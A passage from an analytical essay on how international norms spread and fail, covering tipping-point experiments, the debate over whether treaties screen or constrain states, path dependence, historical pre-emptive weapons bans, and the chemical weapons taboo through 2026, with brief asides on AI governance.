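where *b* is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and *p* is the maximum penalty for a mismatch. When the benefit is 14 per cent of the penalty, for example, the threshold is 43 per cent. The model predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35 per cent and would otherwise be stuck. It was right for 23 of the 24 groups in the four conditions that varied the threshold, which are the first four rows below.

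| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about likely preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest adopters | 43% | 3 of 6 |
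| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Everyone in the baseline groups eventually had a reason to prefer green, but all six groups kept choosing blue. Participants who could set the penalty made it too high and raised it over time, partly to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Social pressure can evidently keep a norm in place after a group's members would prefer to drop it.

That protection can disappear quickly. The poll left the rewards and penalties unchanged but let people state a preference before acting on it, and five of the six groups then switched. A summit or joint statement might undermine a burdensome international norm in the same way, by showing governments that most of them want to abandon it. Someone still has to go first, and Andreoni and colleagues found that those who did were more tolerant of risk and less fond of conforming. Most of them would have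 earned more if everyone had kept to blue throughout.

In both experiments, a player who deviates alone loses money because the aim is to match a partner, whereas the lone violator of a norm of restraint may gain the most. A state that keeps a banned weapon after its rivals have destroyed theirs gains an advantage, so wider adoption can increase the temptation to cheat. This difference between the games and international politics matters more than the games' size, and it means that neither the 25 per cent nor the 35 per cent figure can be applied to such a norm.

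The players were also equals who met at random, whereas states differ greatly in power and deal mostly with neighbours, allies and rivals. The confederates in the naming game never wavered because they were following the researchers' instructions, but a government that champions a norm can lose an election. The experiments do establish that tipping happens, that a few people can decide the outcome, and that the critical share changes with the incentives.

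### Three motives for joining

Researchers supply the incentives in laboratory experiments, but for states, Finnemore and Sikkink propose three motives for adopting a norm that others have adopted: legitimation, conformity and esteem. All three depend on identity. Once enough states have endorsed a norm, people come to expect all states, or a particular kind of state, such as a liberal or a European one, to follow it. Governments that want to belong to that group then have a reason to join even if nobody at home is asking them to.

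Legitimation is a government's wish for others to accept it as rightful. A government that others call a rogue loses trust and credibility abroad. It may also lose support at home, because citizens judge their government partly by comparing it with those of other countries and by what foreigners say about it. Finnemore and Sikkink think this helped bring about changes of regime in South Africa, Latin America and southern Europe.

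Conformity is the wish to fit in. Psychologists have found that people will say things that are plainly false to avoid contradicting a group, and that they rely on the group even more when the facts are unclear. Officials who don't know whether a new rule is wise may likewise take its popularity as evidence that it is.

Esteem is a more personal motive. Leaders want to be admired and to respect themselves. Campaigners exploit this by naming individual leaders and pointing out where their actions contradict their words. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that some leaders changed their policies considerably because they disliked being known as human rights violators. But the two scholars admit that it is hard to draw conclusions about states from experiments on individuals.

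It is rarely clear from official speeches which of these motives is at work, but if they matter, states should be keener to endorse norms when their leaders' legitimacy is in doubt or when a government is unsure of its country's standing in the world. Amy Gurowitz, whose work Finnemore and Sikkink cite, argued that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because it felt less secure as a political leader. Japan and Germany differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't settle the matter.

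The motives probably also differ in how long they last. A government that joined to fit in has less reason to stay once others leave, as in the reverse bandwagon described above. Esteem may depend on who is in office, since a new leader may care about a different audience's opinion. Legitimation could last longer if citizens regard the norm as a mark of decent government, but it does little to keep a government committed where citizens see the norm as a danger to them.

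### The objection that states join when joining is cheap

A less flattering explanation for a cascade is that the late joiners had little to lose. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, made this argument against what they called the managerial school, a group of scholars who had found that states generally keep their treaties without much enforcement. These scholars concluded that most violations come from vague wording, weak administrative capacity or events outside a government's control, and that help and discussion work better than punishment.

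Downs and colleagues accepted the finding about compliance but not the conclusion drawn from it. They compared that conclusion to the reasoning of a school board member who wants to show that cutting music budgets does no harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 per cent, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose what to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

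On this view, the important feature of an agreement is its depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated the problem with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the agreed tariff cut grows, the benefit of the treaty rises, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut. No threat, even one to end cooperation for ever, can sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, including how much governments value the future, but deeper agreements need stronger punishment throughout.

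Many of the states that signed the landmine treaty neither made mines nor relied on them, so they promised to do what they were already doing. This weakens the treaty as evidence for the power of norms. The same doubt applies to the long lists of countries that have endorsed declarations on AI. It applies less to women's suffrage, which changed who could vote in every country that adopted it.

### Whether a treaty screens or constrains

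Scholars of monetary law have tried to measure how much of a treaty's apparent effect comes from this kind of selection. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, a country can promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current international transactions. It can't formally withdraw the promise, but the IMF doesn't directly punish it for breaking it. In *International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had made the promise were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than countries that had not. She attributed the difference to reputation, arguing that restrictions hurt a government's standing with investors more if it has promised in a treaty not to impose them.

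Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Most of the change came before countries signed, with the share that restricted payments falling from 70 to 31 per cent over the preceding four years or so. The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions, so signing seemed to certify good behaviour more than cause it. Comparing signatories with other countries would then pick up differences that existed before signing.

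To correct for this, von Stein used a statistical model that allows for hidden causes that might lead a government both to sign and to comply, such as a commitment to open markets. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, signing still made new restrictions 13 percentage points less likely. After that the effect almost vanished. Von Stein concluded that the treaty mainly screens out countries that are unlikely to comply and has little power to constrain a country "if the conditions that led a state to sign change".

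Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued in their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that a treaty can both screen and constrain. If governments suffer for breaking a promise, only those that expect to keep it will make it, so a treaty that constrains should also screen. They also found technical faults in von Stein's model. When they kept the model but removed its correction for hidden causes, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Other choices, especially the treatment of time, therefore accounted for much of the difference between von Stein's result and that of the original study.

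They then compared each new signatory with a non-signatory that had looked very similar over the previous four years. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. The margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points, and fewer than 50 of the 66 signatories had a suitable match. Matching can't rule out a hidden difference, such as a finance minister's private determination to keep markets open.

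Simmons and Hopkins are right that evidence of screening doesn't disprove constraint, but the size of the constraint remains uncertain. Their estimate also covers only the year of signing and the year after, when a government's reasons for signing have had little time to change, so it doesn't show whether a promise still binds ten years later, under a different government and in worse conditions.

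### When the cost rises later

An agreement's depth can change while its text stays the same, because depth depends on what states would do without the agreement. A ban on a weapon that nobody needs is shallow, but it becomes deep when war makes the weapon useful. By then, its members may have only the mild penalties that were enough when compliance was easy. An AI company's promise to test its models deepens in the same way when a rival starts releasing untested models.

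The competing accounts predict different reactions to such a change. If a treaty only screens, members whose burden of complying has grown will leave or cheat, and the rest will stay. If many joined because others had, some members whose own burden hasn't changed will follow those who leave. If reputation or social pressure constrains states, at least some of those with a heavier burden will stay and bear it, as the baseline groups did in the blue and green experiment.

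To tell these patterns apart, researchers need to know what each member stood to lose as well as when it left. Neighbouring states often face the same threat at the same time, and competing companies face the same market. Several departures in quick succession can therefore look like a reverse bandwagon even when each member would have left on its own.

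## Rules set before a technology matures

A rule that requires little of governments when they sign it may require much more later, so its timing matters. The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that foresight is so poor early on because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after people have built it into products and come to use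 it widely.

Diplomats often take this as a reason to hurry. A 2019 article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quotes Brazil's warning of a "narrow historical window of opportunity" for dealing with autonomous weapons. But knowledge of a technology grows and control over it shrinks gradually, so governments may at some point have enough of both. Renic says in *New Blog post* that the best time to regulate autonomous weapons is when people expect a battle-ready version soon. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and argues that Collingridge's problem is not a dilemma.

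Collingridge recommended decisions that people could easily correct once they discovered a mistake, rather than rules settled early. That meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing systems that still work tolerably when a forecast proves wrong. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. A rule that is easy to correct is also easy to drop, whereas people who promote early norms usually want rules that later governments will find hard to undo.

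### How early choices harden

In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur explained how a small early lead can decide which technology a market adopts. The lead can grow through increasing returns, where each adoption makes the next one more attractive. Makers spread their fixed costs over more sales, users gain experience, and newcomers want whatever works with other people's equipment. A process is path dependent when early choices make it harder to change course later.

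A Pólya urn is a simple model of the lasting effect of early luck. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Later draws matter much less. In an urn with 50 balls of each colour, one more red ball raises the red share only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent.

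The share of red balls therefore settles down, but nobody can predict where. Before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If the urn has reached *k* red balls and one blue, the chance that red will have a majority in the long run is

1 − (1/2)^*k*.

After one red draw (*k* = 2) that chance is 75 per cent, and after three in a row (*k* = 4) it is about 94 per cent. Yet the first three draws are the same colour half the time.

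In the urn, a lead persists but doesn't tend to grow. A colour with 80 per cent of the balls will, on average, keep about 80 per cent. In Arthur's best-known model of a market, the leader takes everything. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other technology B. Suppose the preference is worth 10 points to each buyer, and every earlier sale of a technology adds 1 point to its value. Once B is more than 10 sales ahead, even buyers who prefer A will choose B, so nobody buys A again.

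The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. People who win an early contest can use public authority to change the rules in their favour. Voters and officials struggle to tell which policy caused which result, so they are slow to notice mistakes. Politicians care most about the next election, while the benefits of reform may take decades. The people who write constitutions and treaties often deliberately make them hard to change.

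The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined a favourite example of path dependence, the standard typewriter keyboard, and found little sound evidence that the rival layout was better. They also argued that a lasting choice, even one that turns out badly, is not an error if nobody could have known better at the time. In their view, economists should worry only when people could have recognized and reached a better alternative but failed to switch. They expected this to be rare, because anyone who can organize a worthwhile switch stands to profit from it.

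Pierson replied that politics has few such entrepreneurs, since nobody owns the gains from a better law. That is a fair answer when the gains are spread thinly over a whole population, but it is weaker for a rule of restraint, because a state or company that breaks the rule may keep most of the gain.

The laws of war contain clear cases of path dependence, in which the choice of forbidden weapons owes a good deal to which ones governments happened to discuss first. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) discusses at length the example of expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and make a larger wound. Governments banned them from war in 1899, building on an 1868 ban on exploding bullets. Police forces and hunters still use them, partly because they are less likely to pass through the target and hit a bystander, but armies have mostly kept to the ban for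 more than a century.

### What happens when the stakes rise

Path dependence can make a rule expensive to abandon, but it does not limit how much abandoning it might be worth. As a rough aid to thinking about this, suppose that an actor complies while

*C* > *G*,

where *C* is what it expects to lose by breaking the rule and *G* is what it expects to gain. *C* includes retaliation, a damaged reputation, opposition at home and the trouble of changing plans that people have built around the rule. An actor that can cheat in secret should discount most of these by the chance that nobody finds out.

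Suppose that *C* rises from 10 to 30 over twenty years, as officials and allies come to rely on the rule, while *G* stays at 5. The rule looks safer every year. If a war then raises *G* to 100, the government still breaks the rule, just as it would have if the war had come in the first year. Observers could not have predicted this from twenty years of compliance while *G* was low.

Higher stakes can also raise *C*, especially when an opponent can retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime the fear of reprisal restrains armies more than international disapproval does. At the start of the Second World War, Germany bombed Warsaw heavily but held back from British cities. Poland could do little in return, whereas Britain had a large bomber force. A rule may therefore hold between rivals of similar strength but fail to protect a weaker country in the same war.

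The inequality assumes that governments calculate whether to break a norm, but they do not always do so. Officials who have internalized a norm may never consider breaking it, and others may break it by accident.

### Five early bans compared

Most of the agreements below fit the idea of a pre-emptive ban, which prohibits a technology before it is widely used, but two fit only loosely. Navies had already fought a world war with submarines when they agreed to the interwar rules, and several states had developed biological weapons before 1972.

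| Rule | Military value when agreed | Later military value | Ease of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Low, but expected to rise | High, as airships and aeroplanes improved | Easy, because air raids are public | Lapsed after five years, and several major powers did not renew it |
| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | High | Very high in the Second World War | Sinkings were obvious, but their circumstances were often disputed | Abandoned by all sides during the war |
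| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Low | Low for decades, perhaps now rising | Launches are easy to see, but their contents are not | No known violation, though under strain |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Doubtful | Still doubtful on the battlefield | Very hard | Most members comply, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Some, with legal substitutes | Some | Injuries would be visible, but a designer's purpose is hard to prove | No army has fielded the weapon |

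At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. They worried that this new and inaccurate machine could cross the front line and attack undefended cities. They had no reason to think its bombs caused more suffering than cannon shells. The ban was temporary because delegates expected steerable, more accurate airships before long.

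Aeroplanes were already flying when a second conference renewed the declaration in 1907. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reports that France, Germany, Japan and Russia had accepted the first version but did not ratify the second. Britain, which had refused the first version, now favoured a ban because aircraft threatened a country that relied on its navy for protection. Each government's view depended heavily on whether it expected to lead in air power or suffer from it. Early in the First World War, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. This did not break the balloon declaration, because Germany's promise had expired. Collingridge would have approved of a rule that came up for review after five years, but the review also made it easy for governments to abandon the rule.

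A rule can evidently collapse even when both sides would prefer to keep it, as happened with the bombing of cities in 1940. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. British and German leaders tried for almost a year to limit their air war to military targets, although their bombers were too inaccurate for this to mean much. On 24 August 1940 several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth blame accident, miscalculation and anger, since neither government had decided that it would gain by attacking cities.

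**Submarines.** Under the customary law of the sea, a warship could sink an enemy merchant vessel only after giving a warning and getting its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main advantage and became very vulnerable, and it had no room for prisoners. Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, but delegates rejected the idea. Many thought the boats would be useful only for defending coasts.

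German submarines mostly followed the old rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it secretly told their captains to fire on submarines that seemed hostile. In November 1914 it also imposed what amounted to a blockade of Germany. Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning in 1915, limited these attacks after American protests, and returned to unrestricted attacks in 1917. After the war, Britain proposed banning submarines, but France and others objected. The naval powers instead restated the old rules in treaties of 1930 and 1936, although nobody had worked out how a submarine could follow them and survive.

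Germany ordered its navy to respect these rules on the day Britain entered the Second World War. Britain again armed its merchant ships, which could now also radio a submarine's position to warships. Within weeks Germany had authorized attacks without warning on several classes of ship. A few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States Navy ordered its fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". At Nuremberg, judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules, but did not count this in his sentence because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways.

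Scholars disagree about whether the norm died. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012) treats it as one that did, while Percy and Sandholtz count it among the norms that changed without dying. The 1936 rules, which were meant to protect merchant crews, remain formally in force, but they protected few crews during the war. Unrestricted attacks had come to offer greater gains, and each side's countermeasures had made compliance more dangerous.

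**Weapons in space.** The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from stationing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in space, and bans weapons of any kind on the moon. Few countries could have put such weapons there in 1967, and those that could already had long-range missiles that served the same purpose more cheaply. Scharre and Lamberth rate the treaty a success because of the weapons' low military value, the clear rule and the small number of states involved.

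The Outer Space Treaty has been easy to comply with for most of its life. It does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit, and several countries have destroyed their own satellites in tests. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which would violate the treaty if Russia placed it in orbit. Russia denied this and vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. If satellites are now valuable enough for a government to want such a weapon, the treaty is under a kind of pressure that was absent in the 1960s.

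**Biological weapons.** Governments first banned the use of bacteriological weapons in 1925, when few of them had any. The 1972 convention also prohibited states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The United States had already given up its programme after concluding that the weapons had limited use in battle. Germs act slowly and can spread back to the army that releases them.

The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was building a new generation of biological weapons when it joined the treaty, and it kept this vast programme secret until after the Cold War. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth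 in 1992.

The ban on biological weapons has a mixed record. The Soviet government broke it for about twenty years, but hid and denied the program and never argued that such weapons were legitimate. No other members openly followed its example. Scharre and Lamberth still call the ban one of the most successful ever, along with the ban on chemical weapons. That judgement is reasonable if the test is whether armies use the weapons, but too generous if the purpose was to stop states from making them, since one of the two greatest military powers did so on an enormous scale.

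Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, but many governments regarded the weapon as science fiction until early 1995, when two lasers that could be used against people's eyes went on sale. Governments adopted the ban that October, and by July 2024 it had 110 parties, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law. The timing fits Renic's advice to act when a usable weapon is close.

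The ban is also narrow. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to aim, disable sensors or dazzle people temporarily. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development, but Watts notes that their main purpose seems to have been to disrupt optical equipment. Governments therefore gave up little, although a weapon that blinds enemy soldiers would be useful and many armies could build one. The ban has lasted for three decades, without inspections and through several wars.

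In these five cases, failure is more closely associated with a large rise in a technology's military value than with difficulty in checking compliance. Everyone could see the air raids and the sinkings, but the rules on both still failed. Secrecy mattered for biological weapons because it let the Soviet Union cheat without facing the consequences of being caught.

### Which weapons tolerate regulation

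Scharre and Lamberth compared these bans with many others, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Their summary table lists 29 of its 44 entries as at least partly successful, 12 as failed, short-lived or later collapsed, and 3 as having unknown results. They conclude that success depends on whether states want a rule and whether the rule can work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilizing it seems. A workable rule is clear, is possible to comply with, lets states observe one another, and needs few countries to agree. Whether the rule is legally binding seems to make little difference.

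They also found that complete bans generally work better than rules about how to use a weapon. Rules that let armies use bombers, submarines, landmines or incendiary weapons in some circumstances mostly failed to protect civilians. This may be because a simple rule is easier to follow in the confusion of war. It may also be because governments accept complete bans mainly on weapons they can do without, and insist on partial rules for weapons they mean to use. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, for example, but other countries refused because they valued them. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, so it does not prove that a complete ban on submarines would have held.

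For technologies that are still developing, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules about a weapon's purpose over rules about its technical details. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets covers projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams. That limit is now obsolete, because modern armies routinely use tracer rounds and small grenades that break it, but they still do not generally use bullets meant to explode inside a person. The 1899 declaration on gas had a similar flaw. It covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and Germany later released gas from canisters. But under a rule about purpose, a government can claim a lawful purpose for a weapon with several uses, as the landmine campaigners feared.

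Watts looked for traits of the weapons themselves that would predict whether states accept limits on them. He found six:

- Effectiveness matters most. States resist limits on weapons that reach previously protected enemies, as aircraft and submarines did, or that can win a war outright.
- Novelty has a mixed record. Governments accepted early limits on bombing from the air but resisted limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
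- Deployment makes a ban harder, since armies plan and train around weapons they already have.
- Medical compatibility means that field hospitals can treat the wounds. States readily banned fragments that X-rays cannot detect, but have seldom restricted weapons that cause ordinary wounds.
- Disruptiveness attracts attempts at regulation, usually from whoever is on top, and these nearly always fail. A church council's ban on the crossbow in 1139 did not save mounted knights.
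- Notoriety makes limits more likely, and campaigners can create it.

Watts admits that politics, religion, timing and individual personalities may outweigh all six traits. The traits can also conflict. A new weapon is easier to ban because no army depends on it, but governments may be reluctant to give up something whose value they don't yet know. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied the model to autonomous weapons and judged that resistance to regulation would prevail, mainly because their effectiveness was uncertain. He thought a widely ratified treaty specific to them was unlikely in the near future. Six years later, when Scharre and Lamberth wrote, states had still not agreed on one. This outcome supports the model better than its fit with older weapons does, because Watts drew the traits from the histories of those weapons.

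Military AI has several of the features that Scharre and Lamberth associate with failed arms control. Many countries and companies can obtain it, inspectors would struggle to check software, and "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth compare a complete ban on military AI to a promise by nineteenth-century states not to use industrial technology in war. States did ban some products of industry, such as exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth think that narrow rules on particular uses of AI could succeed too.

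### How far a few cases can be trusted

True pre-emptive bans are very rare, and the five agreements above are famous examples with contrasting outcomes, not a random sample. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of military value, clarity, secrecy and the number of states involved. Only the balloon and submarine rules have been tested by world wars between great powers. Scharre and Lamberth's longer list is also selective, since it consists mostly of agreements that governments were willing to make, and states often sign what they already intend to do, as Downs and colleagues argued. The verdicts in the list are Scharre and Lamberth's own judgments, and some entries cover several treaties while others cover one.

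Judgements of military value are especially prone to hindsight bias. A weapon that no army has used tends to look useless, and researchers may then conclude that the ban held for that reason. They can avoid this by relying on what officers and ministers wrote before the outcome was known. Those judgements may have been wrong, as they were about submarines in 1899, but a government decides whether to sign based on what it believes at the time.

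A fairer sample would include every proposal a particular conference considered, whether or not it succeeded. The Hague conference of 1899 considered at least four technologies that were new or changing quickly. It rejected a ban on submarines and adopted declarations on balloons, gas shells and expanding bullets. Of the three declarations, only the ban on expanding bullets kept its weapon largely off the battlefield in the First World War.

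## What keeps a prohibition standing: chemical weapons and nuclear testing

The 1899 declaration on gas shells failed to prevent gas warfare in the First World War, but it became the basis of one of the strongest prohibitions in the laws of war. The record of the ban on nuclear testing is just as hard to predict from its legal text. The 1996 test-ban treaty has never entered into force, yet North Korea is the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion this century.

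The ban on chemical weapons relies heavily on the stigma of using them, which disgraces a government whatever its reasons. Restraint in nuclear testing owes more to a monitoring network that makes explosions hard to hide, and to laboratory methods that give weapons designers most of what they used to learn from testing. Stigma and monitoring raise what a government expects to lose by breaking a rule, while a substitute for the banned activity reduces what it can gain.

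### How gas became a disgrace

Price, who later studied the landmine campaign, traced the ban on chemical weapons with a method called genealogy. This means looking for the accidents and arguments that produced a moral rule, without assuming that the rule follows from the nature of the thing forbidden. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, the delegates at The Hague expected little of their declaration. No army had a gas shell in 1899, and governments accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. It applied only in wars among the countries that had agreed to it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the fighting.

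In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders near the Belgian town of Ypres, and its enemies soon used gas too. Germany challenged the central claim behind the ban by arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Some people still found this persuasive after the war. In the United States Senate, David Reed complained that a ban would force American troops to shoot or stab enemies they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed.

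The ban revived partly because supporters of gas exaggerated its power. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being closed in peacetime. Both publicized terrifying new weapons, although soldiers could protect themselves against gas better than against most other recent weapons. Opponents of gas repeated the same stories, and public fear put a ban back on the diplomatic agenda.

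At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. But the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on using gas first. Delegates agreed because the ban seemed to repeat earlier ones and left their governments free to prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but it was the model for the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Each ban therefore drew its authority from an earlier one that governments had broken or never brought into force.

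The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war but let governments make and store it. Many countries joined with reservations, formal conditions under which they would obey the protocol only towards other members, and only until an enemy used gas first. The United States signed the protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1975.

### Stigma, fear and usefulness

Italy had joined the protocol before it used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. It said that Ethiopia was not "worthy of the rank of a civilized nation", rather than claiming that gas was humane. Some observers then expected every army to use gas in the next European war. Japan used gas in China and Germany murdered people with it in extermination camps, but the main European armies did not use it against one another on the battlefield.

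Historians usually give three reasons why armies largely refrained from using gas in the Second World War: each side threatened to retaliate, governments and the public detested gas, and armies had not prepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald accept all three but argue that the stigma against gas contributed to the other two. Armies were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Fear of retaliation also needs explaining, since it did not stop governments from burning cities or sinking merchant ships. Gas frightened them more because they had spent decades describing it as a weapon that civilized countries did not use.

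Price and Tannenwald add that armies have often held back when the enemy could not reply with gas. Their examples include the wars in Korea and Vietnam and the fighting on the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves. Some of these examples are weaker than they look, because Japan had gas of its own and American troops used tear gas in Vietnam, which the US government said the protocol did not cover.

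The record of violations gives more support to deterrence. Ethiopia, China, Iran and the Syrian rebels all suffered gas attacks, and none of them could reply on the same scale. But if fear of reprisal were the only restraint, gas should also have appeared in dozens of other wars between unequal armies. Stigma helps to explain why it did not. The effect of fear is harder to separate from that of the old distinction between civilized and uncivilized enemies, because the countries that Europeans called uncivilized were usually the ones without gas.

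Another possibility is that armies gave up gas because it was a poor weapon that depended on the wind and was awkward to transport. Price and Tannenwald reply that military planners never agreed on this and often judged gas useful. This fairly answers the claim that gas was worthless, but no major power has come to believe that it needed gas to avoid defeat, as Germany believed it needed submarines, so the norm has not faced that pressure.

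Scholars also disagree about where the revulsion comes from. *Poison weapons taboo* contrasts Michael Mandelbaum's suggestion that humans evolved an aversion to poison with Price's view that rulers wanted to exclude a weapon they could not defend against. A third scholar, Moon, called the origins "deep and ultimately mysterious". An inborn aversion might explain why people dislike poison, but not why politicians openly defended gas in the 1920s and almost never did by the 1980s.

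### Iraq, the 1993 convention and Syria

Iraq used gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. It did not admit this until the last year of the war with Iran, and even then it professed support for the general rule against using gas and said it had been defending its territory. Other governments reacted weakly. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, regards their reaction as typical of the period since the First World War, when governments had quietly tolerated the use of gas outside the industrialized world.

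Governments then strengthened the rule with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and forbids members to make or store chemical weapons as well as to use them. It also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their stocks and destroy them under supervision. Inspectors also visit commercial plants that handle chemicals with both peaceful and military uses. InDepthNews' *All stakeholders have a role to play* reports more than 4,000 of these visits, in over 80 countries. The last declared stockpile was gone by July 2023, after 26 years of work, as the OPCW's then head recounts in Arias (2024), *In the Post Destruction Era, a Continuous Need for the OPCW*. A member that wants to break the older rule by using nerve gas now has to build an arsenal in secret first.

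Several Arab governments at first opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention because Israel had nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald interpret this as a sign of the norm's strength, because the governments objected to a double standard about possession but did not defend using gas.

In August 2013 a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed about 1,400 people, by the figure Price uses. He argued soon afterwards that the violation was reinforcing the taboo on chemical weapons. Both sides in Syria's civil war denied responsibility, foreign governments condemned the attack, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Some 100,000 deaths from other weapons had produced no comparable response.

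That contrast troubled critics. The political scientist John Mueller doubted that gas was worse than a rifle, and others asked whether governments were defending the wrong norm. Price conceded that gas may not be a worse way to die, and that the taboo has helped make "conventional" weapons seem normal. But he saw no evidence that governments would have done more about other kinds of killing if they had cared less about gas.

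Later events were less encouraging than Price had hoped. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, but *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons. Neither the disgrace nor an American missile strike in 2017 stopped him. Price was right that other governments would not rush to copy Syria, but stigma had little effect on a ruler who was already an outcast and was fighting to stay in power.

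### Chemical weapons in 2026

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has let inspectors in. In March, OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had found in Syria's declarations remained unresolved, and that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the weapons programme. In January, inspectors travelled to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that the cylinders had reportedly gone to a scrapyard. By August they had verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). It is much harder for inspectors to find weapons a government has hidden than to confirm that it has destroyed the ones it declared.

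The OPCW is also still investigating old attacks. In January it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of a Syrian air force unit dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

In Ukraine the main confirmed agent is CS, a tear gas that police use. The convention forbids it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers under attack can't tell at once whether a gas is lethal and may retaliate with something worse. The OPCW has sent experts to Ukraine three times, and their reports confirm CS in battlefield samples. By November 2026 Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 cases in which it says Russia used chemical munitions, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026). This count comes from one side in the war, and the OPCW says allegations against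 both sides continue to grow.

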